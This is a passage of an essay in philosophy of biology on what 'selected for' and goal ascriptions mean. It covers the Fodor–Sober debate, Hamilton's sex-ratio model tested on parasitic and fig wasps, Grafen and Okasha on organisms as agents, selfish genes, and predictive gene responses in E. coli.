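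Dennett and Fodor argued about this again in 2007, in letters reprinted in Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism*. The subject was spandrels, the spaces that builders inevitably create when they set a dome on arches. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had borrowed the word for biological traits that are by-products of others. Dennett pointed out that there can't be spandrels without adaptations. Fodor answered that the distinction is clear enough for a building, where an architect wanted the arches and got the spandrels with them, but he was asking whether it still makes sense where it's generally agreed that there is no architect.

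### A sieve and a hundred balls

The philosopher Elliott Sober had described such a case years before, using a toy sieve. Suppose the toy contains 100 balls, of which 40 are small and green and 60 are large and have other colours, and its holes are big enough only for the small ones. When a child shakes the toy, the small green balls drop through and the large ones stay behind.

All the small balls passed through the sieve and no others did, but the small balls were also the only green ones, so we can't tell from what passed whether size or colour mattered. If the child paints a large ball green, it still stays behind, and if she paints a small one red, it still drops through, so the balls passed because of their size and not their colour.

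Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it do better on average than individuals that lack it, and selection for a trait when having it causes them to do better. In the toy, there was selection of small balls and of green balls, but selection for smallness only. The distinction doesn't require size and colour to be perfectly correlated. If ten of the large balls had been green, 40 of the 50 green balls would have passed and no balls of other colours would have, so there would still have been selection of green balls but not for greenness.

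This explains, without appealing to a mind, why "selected for" is an intensional context. "The ball passed because it was small" is true and "the ball passed because it was green" is false, even though "small" and "green" picked out the same balls. Claims about which property caused an outcome generally work this way. Fodor had complained that teleosemantics is circular because it explains the intentionality of thoughts using selection for, which has the same logical peculiarity. That complaint fails if the peculiarity comes from causation, which operates in sieves as well as brains.

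Sober also thinks Fodor's conclusion is too extreme to accept. If nothing was ever selected for, then no trait ever caused its bearers to survive and reproduce better. Biologists who think they have excellent evidence that agricultural pests were selected for resistance to DDT, or moths for dark colouring, would be mistaken.

Fodor discussed the toy in *Against Darwinism*. He agreed that it sorts by shape (his version had round red marbles and square ones of other colours), but he attributed this to its mechanism rather than to a law of selection. He also thought the toy a poor model of evolution, because it would work the same way with a single marble, whereas every Darwinian explanation involves competition. Sober replies that Fodor has now admitted that mechanisms, as well as minds and laws, can settle what was selected for. Nature contains mechanisms too, such as a frog's gut, which extracts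 nourishment from a fly's tissues but not from its colour, and did so in ancestral frogs as well. Competition determines how much a meal benefits a frog, but not which property of the fly makes it nourishing.

### What the theory can pick out

Fodor's later position is different. He and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), and answered its mostly negative reviews in an update for the paperback. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, had taken the book to claim that when two traits are perfectly correlated, there can't be selection for one but not the other. In the update, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call it preposterous to deny that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes fitness, or that scientists can find out which. They object instead that the theory of natural selection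 can't draw the distinction. An experimenter can remove one trait and see whether the effect remains, but natural selection, they say, can't run experiments, look inside an organism or consult a designer, and can only "recognize correlations" between traits and fitness.

This concession grants most of what the ultimate reading needs, which is only that a trait persists because of a certain effect. If there are facts about which traits caused success, there can be facts of that kind. The remaining complaint treats natural selection as a poor scientist. The sieve can't run experiments or recognise anything either, but it still holds back a large green ball. Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, makes a similar point about foxes. If swift foxes also have smooth tails, evolution doesn't have to identify which trait helps them, and a biologist who wants to know can do the experiment.

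Harnad also reverses Fodor's comparison with breeding, which starts from a breeder who has something in mind and finds that nature doesn't. He starts instead from the general process by which an environment affects which heritable traits reach the next generation, and treats a breeder as one unusual part of some animals' environment. Intentions make it easier to discover what a breeder was selecting for, because we can ask. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini mention that animals bred for wool or milk have also ended up with floppy ears and curly tails, which nobody wanted. But Granny's intentions affect which zinnias survive only through what she does with them, just as a heron's eyesight affects which frogs survive.

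A more serious objection is that Sober's definition makes evolutionary explanation empty. Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote in his review of the book that if one of two linked traits causes greater reproductive success, it is being selected for in the sense that matters to evolutionary theory. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the theory is supposed to explain why a creature has a trait by saying that the trait was selected for. If "selected for" just means "caused reproductive success", the explanation amounts to saying that the trait caused success because it caused success, which is like explaining that a man is unmarried by saying he is a bachelor.

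The theory is meant to explain why the trait is common now. This would be a good objection if the theory were meant to explain why the trait caused success, but a trait can cause success without becoming common. A frog that snaps accurately because it grew up in warm water may leave many offspring, but if they don't inherit its accuracy, accurate frogs will be no more common in the next generation. Harnad stresses that inheritance is required. He concedes that the principle of natural selection is close to a tautology, but it was a discovery that traits vary, that offspring inherit some of the variations, and that the inherited ones affect survival.

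### Are there laws of selection?

Sober also rejects the claim that there are no laws of selection. He thinks Fodor looked for them in the wrong form. "Big is better than small" fails as a law because it leaves out the environment, which for Sober includes the weather, other species and the organism's other traits. He thinks there are general statements that specify these conditions and hold wherever they are met. His main candidate is R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the ratio of sons to daughters. Biologists call it a model, and Sober regards it as a mathematical truth, but it supports counterfactuals.

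He adds that the theory can explain a good deal through selection *of* traits alone. Suppose that individuals meet in pairs, and that an altruist gives up *c* offspring so that its partner has *b* more. Let *p* be the chance that an altruist's partner is also an altruist, and *q* the chance that a selfish individual's partner is one. Compared with an individual that neither gives nor receives, an altruist averages *pb* − *c* extra offspring and a selfish individual averages *qb*. Altruists therefore do better when (*p* − *q*)*b* is greater than *c*, or, writing *r* for *p* − *q*, when *r* > *c*/*b*. If an altruist gives up one offspring so that its partner has three more, altruism will tend to spread only when *r* is above one third. The formula applies equally to monkeys and microbes, whatever the help consists of.

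Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think that real laws of evolution would have to be complicated in a way that no other science's laws are. The law of gravity has variables only for masses and distances. A law specifying which traits succeed would need a variable for every kind of creature and environment, and they note that more than ten thousand species are said to share New York's Central Park. Models like Sober's avoid this problem by taking costs and benefits as given, so they don't explain what makes a tongue-snap beneficial to a frog.

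Rosenberg agrees with Fodor that there are no laws of selection, but thinks this doesn't matter. He uses the example of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in our blood and also makes it red. Animals that depended on haemoglobin would have done worse if it had bound oxygen badly, but there is no similar reason to think they would have done worse if it had not been red. Ordinary chemistry and the conditions under which animals came to breathe oxygen make the first counterfactual true and the second false. This seems the best answer to Fodor's third step, because even if the counterfactuals need laws to support them, those needn't be laws about selection.

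### Rosenberg's bargain

Rosenberg objects to the phrase "selected for" on the grounds that, strictly, there is only selection *against*. The environment is a passive filter that removes whatever falls below some local threshold and lets through helpful traits, neutral ones, and even harmful ones tied to something useful. Suppose a gene for a harmful protein lies next to a gene for a beneficial one on the same chromosome. The two will usually pass to offspring together, so the harmful gene may persist. Selection can begin to remove it only after the chromosome happens to break between them.

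This is a useful warning against assuming that every surviving trait is there for a reason, but it does little to weaken the ultimate reading. If frogs that missed flies starved and frogs that caught them did not, the snap persists because it caught flies, whether we say that selection favoured the good snappers or eliminated the bad ones.

Rosenberg goes further and concludes that thoughts, ours included, lack definite contents. He agrees with Fodor that natural selection can't supply them, but he also holds that selection is the only physically possible way to build a brain that guides purposive behaviour. Fodor was convinced that thoughts have definite contents, so he blamed Darwin's theory. Rosenberg thinks neuroscientists should stop looking for a theory that gives thoughts definite contents. He compares Fodor to Einstein, who in 1935 pointed out a consequence of quantum mechanics that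 he found absurd but that later turned out to be true.

A person who thinks "there's a fly in my soup" will find this hard to believe, because she seems to know that she isn't thinking about flies-or-pellets. Rosenberg's account of haemoglobin also suggests that selection can draw finer distinctions than he allows when he discusses minds. If chemistry can separate carrying oxygen from being red, the workings of frogs can separate catching food from catching flies-or-pellets, because no ancestral frog benefited from a pellet. Rosenberg points out that stranger properties, such as "binds oxygen or is hexed" (blessed by a witch), cause trouble for every law in science. If physicists can disregard them, biologists presumably can too.

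In *Granny versus mother nature*, Dennett (1996) took Fodor to be arguing that no theory of intentionality can rest on evolution because nothing in the process of natural selection represents anything. Dennett thought this overlooked the chief beauty of Darwin's idea. Living things came gradually from non-living ones, and he thought meaning could likewise come by small steps from what has no meaning. He is right that a product needn't share the features of the process that made it, since a process that can't see produced eyes. This removes one reason to think evolved creatures can't represent flies, but it doesn't settle whether a particular frog represents flies, food or small dark things.

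Human motives raise the same difficulty. Fodor asks whether selection favoured parents who care about their children or parents who care only about spreading their genes, and he thinks we can't tell from the effects on fitness. We could tell if the two motives had led ancestral parents to act differently, for example towards an adopted child. If both motives would always have led to the same acts, we could find out only by studying living parents.

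### Detecting, catching and digesting

The causal reply leaves one difficulty, because a successful snap is part of a chain and every link contributed to the success of ancestral frogs. A small dark shape moves across the frog's retina, a signal passes to the tongue, the tongue brings in a fly, the gut digests it, and the frog lives to breed. Ancestral frogs that couldn't detect small dark things went hungry, and so did those that detected them but missed. Sober's definition therefore allows selection for detecting small dark things, catching flies and getting nourishment, all at once.

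Imagining cases in which small dark things, flies and food don't go together, as the child did with her paint, helps only a little. Snapping at small dark things would have been useless if they had been pellets, which suggests that the snap was for catching flies. But catching flies would have been useless if they had contained no nourishment, which suggests that it was for getting food. Fodor concedes in a note that if pellets were edible, selection would favour frogs that snapped at those as well. If all the flies had been white and the frog's eye had responded only to dark things, the frog would have starved among plenty of food, which is a reason to say that the eye, at least, was selected for detecting small dark things.

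Millikan chooses a link late in the chain. She asks which conditions explain how flicking the tongue in response to the signal helped frogs reproduce. It didn't directly matter that the object was a black speck or cast a shadow on the retina, so the signal does not mean "black speck here now". But she doesn't claim that it means precisely "fly". The cause of the frog's success might be the presence of a fly, nutrition or particular protein molecules, and she thinks there is probably no principled way to choose between these descriptions. She regards this vagueness as harmless because uncertainty about "fly" and "food" in the frog doesn't spread to everything else that animals represent.

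Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, chooses the early link. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), she argues that a perceptual signal represents what the perceptual system has the function of responding to. Her main example is the toad, and she relies on laboratory studies of which visible features make toads hunt. A toad's visual system responds to size, shape and motion but can't respond to nutritiousness as such, so on her view the signal represents something small and moving in a certain way.

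Their choices lead them to disagree about the pellet. Millikan holds that a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it, because no food was there. For Neander, the frog saw accurately but was unlucky. It would have made an error only if its visual system had malfunctioned, for instance by producing the signal when nothing small was moving. Neander's choice suits a physiologist who wants to know what the eye and brain are doing, while Millikan's suits someone who wants to know why the whole arrangement keeps frogs alive. Both links are real parts of the history, so the history alone doesn't seem to favour either choice.

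Whether the snap was selected for catching flies or for getting food matters much less for the ultimate reading than for teleosemantics. An action can have several purposes when each serves the next, as when a man turns a key to open a door and opens the door to get out of the rain. In the same way, the frog can snap both to catch flies and to get food. A signal that represents something needs a more definite answer, because it must be either right or wrong when a pellet goes by.

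Selection can also pull a trait in two directions, which may leave even its function unclear. Millikan mentions the peacock's tail, an awkward compromise between flying and attracting mates. She imagines a sense organ under similar pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information, each needed for a separate purpose, and thinks its signals would be ambiguous between them. In other cases, a trait's function covers things it was never specifically selected to handle. Millikan says our digestive systems are designed to digest chocolate mousse, although no ancestor was selected for digesting it in particular.

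To find out whether the frog itself has flies as a goal, we would have to watch what it does after a mistake. If an animal tried a few pellets and then ignored them while still taking flies, we would have some reason to think it had been after food. Frogs are unlikely to do this. Rosenberg admits in a footnote that they make a bad example for theories of content that rely on learning, because rewards and penalties hardly change what they do.

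## Sex ratios as strategies of parents and of chromosomes

In some parasitic wasps, when several mothers lay eggs in the same place, each lays a larger share of sons than she would alone. Biologists can roughly predict that share from an equation. They call the behaviour a sex-ratio strategy, borrowing the word "strategy" from game theorists, who first used it for the plans of people who think about each other's moves.

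### Why a mother should lay few sons

Females of *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp, lay their eggs on fly pupae, which the young wasps feed on. *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* reports that the males emerge first and cannot fly, so they stay nearby and compete to mate with the females as these emerge. The females usually mate once and then fly off to find new pupae. Fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons. A mother can therefore control the sex of each egg, and Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp* that she does this by influencing which eggs receive sperm.

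In Fisher's model, selection in a large population that mates at random favours equal investment in sons and daughters. Sober put this model forward as a law of selection. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so when males are rare, the average son has more offspring than the average daughter, and mothers who produce extra sons have more grandchildren.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967) that the argument fails when brothers compete for the same few mates, a situation he called local mate competition. If only one mother lays eggs on a pupa, a few sons can mate with all her daughters, and an extra son only takes matings from his brothers. An extra daughter would bear young of her own and give her brothers another mate. Hamilton looked for an "unbeatable" proportion of sons, meaning that no mother could gain by producing a different proportion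 once all the others had adopted it.

Suppose that *n* unrelated mothers each lay *N* eggs on a patch. All but one lay a proportion *r* of sons, and the remaining mother, a mutant, lays a proportion *x*. Their offspring mate at random within the patch, and each mated daughter has *K* young. The mutant has grandchildren by two routes:

- Her *N*(1 − *x*) daughters have *K* young each.
- Her sons obtain a share *x*/(*x* + (*n* − 1)*r*) of the matings. The patch contains *N*[(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)] females, and each of them also has *K* young.

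Adding the two and dividing by *NK* gives the mutant's success:

*W* = (1 − *x*) + [*x*/(*x* + (*n* − 1)*r*)] × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)]

A grandchild whose parents are both the mutant's children counts twice. That is correct, because it can inherit her genes from either parent.

If *r* is unbeatable, the mutant does best when *x* equals *r*, so the slope of *W* at that point must be zero:

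−1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)/(*nr*) − 1/*n* = 0

The first term is the daughter she gives up for an extra son. The second is the gain from her sons' larger share of the matings, and the third is what her sons lose because the patch has one female fewer. Multiplying by *nr* gives (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*) = (*n* + 1)*r*, and therefore

*r* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n*)

With two mothers, the unbeatable proportion of sons is a quarter. If each lays 100 eggs and 25 of them are sons, each mother's children have 150 matings in total, 75 by her daughters and 75 by her sons. If one mother lays 50 sons instead, they get two thirds of the matings, but there are only 125 females to mate with, so her total falls to about 133. If she lays only 10 sons, it falls to about 137. With five mothers the proportion is 0.4, and with very many it approaches Fisher's half. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which would leave her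 daughters unmated. Hamilton pointed out that the model assumes all females mate, so a lone mother should lay just enough sons to mate with her daughters.

The calculation treats sons and daughters as equally good carriers of their mother's genes. This is slightly wrong for wasps, because sons have no father. When brothers mate with sisters, the inbreeding makes daughters more closely related to their mothers but doesn't change the relatedness of sons, so selection favours slightly more daughters. If every patch has *n* mothers, the corrected proportion of sons for wasps is (*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/(*n*(4*n* − 1)). *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship* (Gardner and Hardy, 2020) reaches the same results without counting grandchildren. It adds up the young on the patch, weighting each by its genetic relationship to the mother and its expected contribution to later generations.

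| Mothers on the patch | Simple formula | Corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### How closely wasps follow the formula

Fig wasps are convenient for testing this. A female enters a fig through a narrow opening and lays her eggs in the flowers inside. In many species she dies there, so biologists can count the mothers by counting bodies. Her offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters leave. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) gathered 36 data sets on 25 species in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*. The proportion of sons nearly always rose when a fig had a second mother, and fell in only 2 of 33 data sets.

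The exact proportions fit less well. The average proportion of sons was 0.015 below the corrected formula in broods of two mothers and 0.043 below it in broods of three. Lone mothers, by contrast, laid about 12% sons, though one male to 24 females seems to be enough in large broods. The extra sons may help their sisters leave the fig, since males chew the exit hole. In one species a single male manages this 63% of the time, and four males 89% of the time. Greeff and Kjellberg also repeat the biologist Steven Orzack's complaint that most studies average over the mothers in a fig. The theory is about what each mother should do, and the average can match its prediction even if no individual mother does.

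Gardner and Hardy extended the theory to mothers who are sisters. Sisters' sons are related, so competition between them is wasteful too, and sisters who share a host should lay even fewer sons than strangers do. They compared this prediction with 123 broods of *Goniozus nephantidis*, a parasitic wasp that Hardy and two other colleagues had kept in groups of one to eight mothers. Sisters' broods were about 10% male, much like those of lone mothers, and strangers' broods were about 40% male. The difference is large and in the predicted direction, but the model explained only about 9% of the variation between broods. It also fitted best when it assumed that the wasps never inbreed, which Gardner and Hardy think unlikely. *Wasp sex ratios when females on a patch are related* reports two experiments in which *Nasonia* mothers, contrary to the prediction, laid the same proportion of sons whether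 or not they shared a patch with a relative.

Greeff and Kjellberg's calculations help explain why the fit is loose. They show that selection strongly favours laying few sons but only weakly favours laying exactly the best number. In a population where every mother lays 50% sons, a lone mother who lays 10% sons increases her fitness by 80%. If two mothers lay 210 eggs each, the best number of sons is 45, but a mother who lays anywhere from 42 to 48 loses only about a thousandth of her fitness.

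### What the mother responds to

A mother could follow the formula fairly well without counting anyone. Shuker and West (2004), in *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, separated a *Nasonia* mother's response to other females from her response to the eggs they had left on the host. The eggs accounted for most of the shift towards sons, and the presence of other females had a smaller effect. Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues, in *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, used genetic markers to work out which wild mother had laid which eggs, and found that a mother's sex ratio varied with her share of the eggs on the host. This makes sense because a mother with only a few eggs there risks little competition among her own sons. Shuker, Pen and colleagues (2005), in *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition*, found that mothers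 laid different sex ratios on different hosts within one patch, in the directions that theory predicts.

In the part of the procedure that Greeff and Kjellberg describe, the first *Nasonia* mother on a host lays at least three daughters before any sons, while a second mother lays at least seven sons before any daughters. Nobody has yet traced how the wasp's nervous system produces these sequences. *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation* reports finding no genes whose activity in the head differed between females laying alone and females laying in company.

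Many fig wasp mothers use a simpler procedure, laying mostly sons first and then mostly daughters. Experimenters discovered the order by killing mothers partway through laying, for example by dipping the fig in hot water. If a fig has room for 180 eggs and every mother lays 20 sons before she starts on daughters, a lone mother's brood will be 11% male. Two mothers who share the space equally will produce 22% sons and three will produce 33%, close to the corrected values of 21% and 30%. Five mothers will produce 56%, well above the formula's 38%, and real broods do become mostly male when unnaturally many mothers share a fig. The proportion of sons rises because each mother runs out of space sooner, although none has changed her behaviour in response to the others.

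*Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* attributes the whole shift towards sons, in experiments in Xishuangbanna in China, to mothers interfering with each other. Interference can't explain the whole shift in every species. Researchers cut off the egg-laying organs of the other females in the fig in an experiment on *Elisabethiella baijnathi*, and irradiated the other females so that their eggs wouldn't develop in one on *Blastophaga nipponica*. In both experiments, the untreated mother still laid more sons than she would have alone, so she was responding to the presence of other females. Mothers of *Ceratosolen galili* also respond to females of another species, although that species' sons won't compete with theirs for mates.

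On the ultimate reading, "The mother lays a higher proportion of sons in company in order to have more grandchildren" is true if her response persists because it gave earlier mothers more grandchildren. This is very plausible for the *Nasonia* response to eggs. The sons-first habit of fig wasps may have persisted for a different reason. A mother who doesn't know how many eggs she will manage to lay is safer if she starts with sons, because daughters without brothers may go unmated or be unable to get out of the fig. If that was the only advantage, the higher proportion of sons in company is a by-product of laying sons first. Greeff and Kjellberg think selection probably shaped the order of laying, which three wasp genera share although their last common ancestor lived over 70 million years ago. They think the evidence for selection on the response to company is weak.

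### A strategy without a plan

In evolutionary game theory, a strategy specifies what an individual does in each situation it may meet, and its payoff is the number of offspring it leads to. Individuals inherit their strategies instead of choosing them, and successful strategies become more common. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare mutant can spread in a population that has adopted it. Hamilton's unbeatable sex ratio is an early example. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit 2021) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who argued that if game theory can predict the behaviour of insects, which hardly think, rationality can't be as crucial to the theory as economists had supposed.

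A wasp's strategy is a rule linking a cue to a response, and selection kept it because the responses came close enough to the formula. The biologist's equation uses the number *n*, but the wasp responds only to the eggs on the host or the lack of space in the fig. A state of her nervous system might represent other females' eggs, since it seems to track them and guides her laying. But that state would represent her circumstances, and the proximate reading requires a representation of the outcome. Nothing in the experiments suggests that she represents her grandchildren or the rivalry between her sons. The *Ceratosolen galili* mothers' mistake doesn't settle the matter, because a planner could also mistake one species for another.

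### The organism as a maximising agent

Biologists often go beyond single rules and treat the whole animal as if it were trying to maximise something. Okasha quotes the biologist Alan Grafen, who describes an organism's body and behaviour as an "instrument" that it uses "in pursuit of a maximand". In his formal Darwinism project, Grafen has tried to prove when such language is justified. He proves links between equations for changes in gene frequencies and an optimisation problem, which consists of the options open to an organism and the quantity it should maximise. If every organism has solved its problem, we should expect selection to cause no change in gene frequencies, and it would favour none of the alternative options. Conversely, if both of these things hold, every organism is behaving as if it maximised that quantity.

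The proofs assume that mutation doesn't alter genes as they pass to offspring, and that no chromosome gets into more than its fair share of sperm or eggs. In *Optimization of Inclusive Fitness* (2006), Grafen also assumes that the effects of relatives on one another add up, and that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common the various types are in the population. Sex ratios violate this last assumption, because how well a mother does with 25 sons depends on how many sons other mothers produce. Gardner and Hardy avoid this problem by asking only whether a mother could gain by departing slightly from what everyone else does.

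"Maximise" can also mislead here about who benefits. When two mothers each lay 25 sons in 100 eggs, each is doing the best she can given what the other does, and together they produce 150 daughters. If both laid only 5 sons, and those sons could mate with all the females, there would be 190 daughters and both mothers would have more grandchildren. That arrangement wouldn't last, because either mother could gain by laying more sons.

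Okasha's book examines Grafen's project alongside older models by Fisher and Sewall Wright. According to Wilson, it concludes that there is no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness, because each model needs assumptions that real populations don't always meet. Biologists who treat organisms as well adapted therefore need evidence for each species. Grafen's links also leave open whether a population ever reaches the state in which every organism behaves optimally, and whether selection itself maximises anything.

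In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) replies that Okasha has missed the point of the theory. He thinks Fisher's theorem matters because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and maximising her fitness as her agenda. When relatives affect one another, a modified theorem changes the agenda to maximising inclusive fitness. Neither theorem guarantees that she will succeed. Biologists need an agent and a goal to define the best version of a trait, and they can use that definition to make predictions without believing that any real trait is perfect. Gardner compares agents to the point masses of physics and to the fractional rabbits in models of rabbit populations. He also says that people solve some logical problems far more easily when they are restated in terms of agents with goals.

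Okasha answered that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Veit sides with Okasha and complains that Gardner himself relies on *a priori* arguments for talk of agents. The wasp results support Gardner on the narrower question of whether such talk is useful. Someone who imagines a mother trying to maximise her inclusive fitness will think of comparing sisters with strangers, and that comparison revealed a large difference in *Goniozus* and a surprising lack of one in *Nasonia*. But Gardner's own comparison with fractional rabbits implies that an idea can be useful and still be a fiction, so his defence gives no reason to think that the mother has an agenda on the proximate reading.

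### A chromosome that kills sperm

Male fruit flies have an X and a Y chromosome. Normally half of a male's sperm carry his X and produce daughters, and the other half carry his Y and produce sons. Okasha describes a variant X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that carries "sperm killer" genes. These disrupt sperm development so that a male with this X produces no Y-bearing sperm. He has far fewer working sperm than a normal male and fathers only daughters.

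The trait spread although it harms the fly. Suppose a normal male has 100 offspring, and 50 inherit his X. If the sperm-killing X cuts his offspring to 70, all 70 inherit it, so the chromosome gains 20 copies even though the fly has 30 fewer offspring. Killing sperm would leave the chromosome with fewer copies only if the male had fewer than 50 offspring.

A brood can consist almost entirely of daughters for two different reasons. The lone wasp produces such a brood because mothers who did so had more grandchildren, while the fly produces one because X chromosomes that killed Y-bearing sperm were passed to more offspring. On the ultimate reading, it is true that "the X kills Y-bearing sperm in order to get into more offspring", but false that "the fly kills its own sperm in order to have more offspring", because the killing leaves the fly with fewer offspring.

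The fly also violates Grafen's assumption that chromosomes get only their fair share of the sperm. Most of the fly's other genes do better when the fly has more offspring. As males become rare, these genes also benefit from being in a male that can father sons, because the average son then has more offspring than the average daughter. A gene elsewhere in the fly that stopped the killing could therefore spread, and some of the fly's genes would then counteract others.

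### Whose goal is it?

Okasha uses the fly to explain why it matters whether an organism's traits serve one overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. For a person, he says, this unity requires that her goals be reasonably consistent with one another and that her actions tend to further them. If she departs from this too far or too often, we can no longer say what she is trying to do. The fly falls short in a similar way, because its courtship evolved by helping flies reproduce, but its sperm-killing did not evolve that way. A biologist who took the fly for a fully unified agent would not understand why it makes so few sperm.

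Okasha's second example is the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, a parasite. An ant infected with this fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there with its jaws. A sheep is then more likely to eat the ant along with the grass, and the fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant looks as if it had two incompatible goals, because its foraging helps it survive while its evening climb endangers it.

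The ant's climbing shows a gap in the ultimate reading. The climbing exists because earlier climbs got ants eaten by sheep, so a literal application of the reading makes "the ant climbs in order to be eaten by a sheep" true, even though being eaten is plainly not the ant's goal. The reading identifies the effect for which selection kept the behaviour, but not whose success that effect served. To ascribe the goal to the ant, we should also require that the effect helped ants survive and reproduce. It helped flukes, so the better sentence is "the fluke makes the ant climb in order to get into a sheep", which is true on the ultimate reading even if the fluke represents neither ants nor sheep.

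Okasha's third example is a hypothetical gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that don't carry a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, and biologists could explain why, but they couldn't explain the killing as something the mouse does to leave more surviving young. Wilson describes a somewhat similar real case in red fire ants. Workers that carry a certain version of a gene kill queens that lack it, apparently recognising them by smell. He asks why we should treat the gene as the agent when whole workers do the killing. The answer depends on why the habit spread. If the attacks persist because they removed a competing version of the gene, and not because they helped the worker's relatives in general, then the gene's success explains them.

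Wilson also objects that unity comes in degrees. People have conflicting goals and still count as agents. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (small structures inside cells with their own DNA) stop the plant from making working pollen. Okasha denies that male sterility is the plant's goal, but Wilson asks why we can't say that the plant tolerates it, or has decided on the whole to put up with it. We can test this with the ultimate reading, on which "the plant tolerates sterility in order to save energy" requires a history in which plants that didn't suppress the mitochondrial genes did better than plants that did. Without such a history, saying that the plant tolerates sterility just redescribes its failure to stop the genes.

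Wilson seems right that no exact amount of conflict turns an organism into a non-agent. Okasha doesn't think an agent needs perfect unity, and he notes that organisms have mechanisms that limit internal conflict. One of these is the fair division of chromosomes among sperm and eggs, which the killer X evades. We can therefore still treat the fly as an agent when we study its courtship, though not when we study its sperm.

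### Selfish genes

Speaking of a chromosome's strategy raises the question of whether genes are selfish, as Richard Dawkins called them in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in *Gene-Juggling* (1979) that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous, and she took Dawkins to be arguing that people's emotional nature is wholly self-interested. Dawkins replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) that he had defined selfishness by its effects rather than motives. An entity is selfish in his sense if it promotes its own survival at the expense of others. He said a critic may dislike this definition but can't substitute her own and then call the result nonsense.

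Dawkins was right on this point, because the sperm-killing X fits his definition of "selfish" and nobody has to suppose that it feels anything. But Midgley had reason to worry about what people would infer from the word. Dawkins's first chapter recommends teaching children generosity because "we are born selfish". That doesn't follow from anything about genes, since a selfish gene in his sense can spread by making people kind, like the driver who stops to help a stranger. Dawkins later admitted that the "born selfish" sentence was a mistake.

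Claims about what genes want can be true only on the ultimate reading. They are false on the proximate reading, because a gene has no inner state that represents its future copies. They do little better on the behavioural reading, because Okasha, as Wilson reports, finds that genes show neither goal-directedness nor flexible behaviour. Wilson also suspects that unity of purpose means little for something whose only purpose is to outcompete its rivals. That seems fair, since a chromosome that does the same thing in every male that carries it has no varied behaviour for a goal to unify.

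The word "gene" is also somewhat ambiguous in these sentences. Gardner says that for Dawkins the agent is a type of gene, which exists in many bodies at once. Gardner prefers to treat each physical scrap of DNA as a miniature organism with relatives, because biologists speak of conflict between the genes an offspring got from its mother and those it got from its father. The same type of gene may come from the mother in one body and from the father in another, so only a particular piece of DNA can be on one side of the conflict.

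Whether we call a gene selfish depends on whether we mean a single copy or the gene as a type. Suppose a gene makes a worker honeybee eat other workers' eggs, which leaves room for the queen's sons. The copy inside that worker may never reach the next generation, but it helps copies in her relatives to do so. On Gardner's view this copy is altruistic, while on Dawkins's view the gene as a type is selfish. Both descriptions fit the same bee and the same history of selection, so observing the bee further could not tell us which is correct.

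## Microbes that prepare for a change before it comes

Some bacteria change their chemistry to suit conditions that have not arrived yet, whereas a wasp that lays extra sons is responding to rivals whose eggs are already on the host. Biologists say that these bacteria predict the coming conditions, but a bacterium is a single cell with no neurons, so it isn't obvious what could make this claim true.

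On the ultimate reading, a bacterium responds to a signal in order to prepare for a later condition if the response persists because prepared cells did better when that condition followed. On the proximate reading, the cell would have to represent what the response achieves. To predict the condition, however, the cell may need only a state that represents it.

### Warmth before the loss of oxygen

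*Escherichia coli* lives in water, soil and the guts of mammals. When a mammal swallows it, the bacterium warms to 37°C at once in the mouth but runs short of oxygen only later, further down. A cell that waited for the oxygen to fall would spend a while with the wrong enzymes. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, therefore reasoned that warmth alone might make *E. coli* behave as if the oxygen had already gone.

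They grew the bacteria in vessels where temperature and oxygen could be changed separately, and measured gene activity across the whole genome. When they warmed the cells from 25°C to 37°C and kept oxygen plentiful, the cells turned down many of the genes they turn down when oxygen falls, including genes for aerobic respiration. The cells also turned up genes for an enzyme complex that suits low oxygen. The correlation between the genome-wide responses to warming and to oxygen loss was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The response to oxygen loss had almost no correlation with the response to ultraviolet light (−0.06) and little with the response to osmotic stress (0.11), so the match was not a general reaction to stress.

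To test whether the cell's chemistry simply ties the two responses together, the team let *E. coli* evolve with the natural order reversed, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase had sped up by more than half. The correlation with the low-oxygen response was also lower in the evolved strain than in the ancestral one, at 0.19 versus 0.53 sixteen minutes after warming and 0.06 versus 0.39 at 44 minutes.

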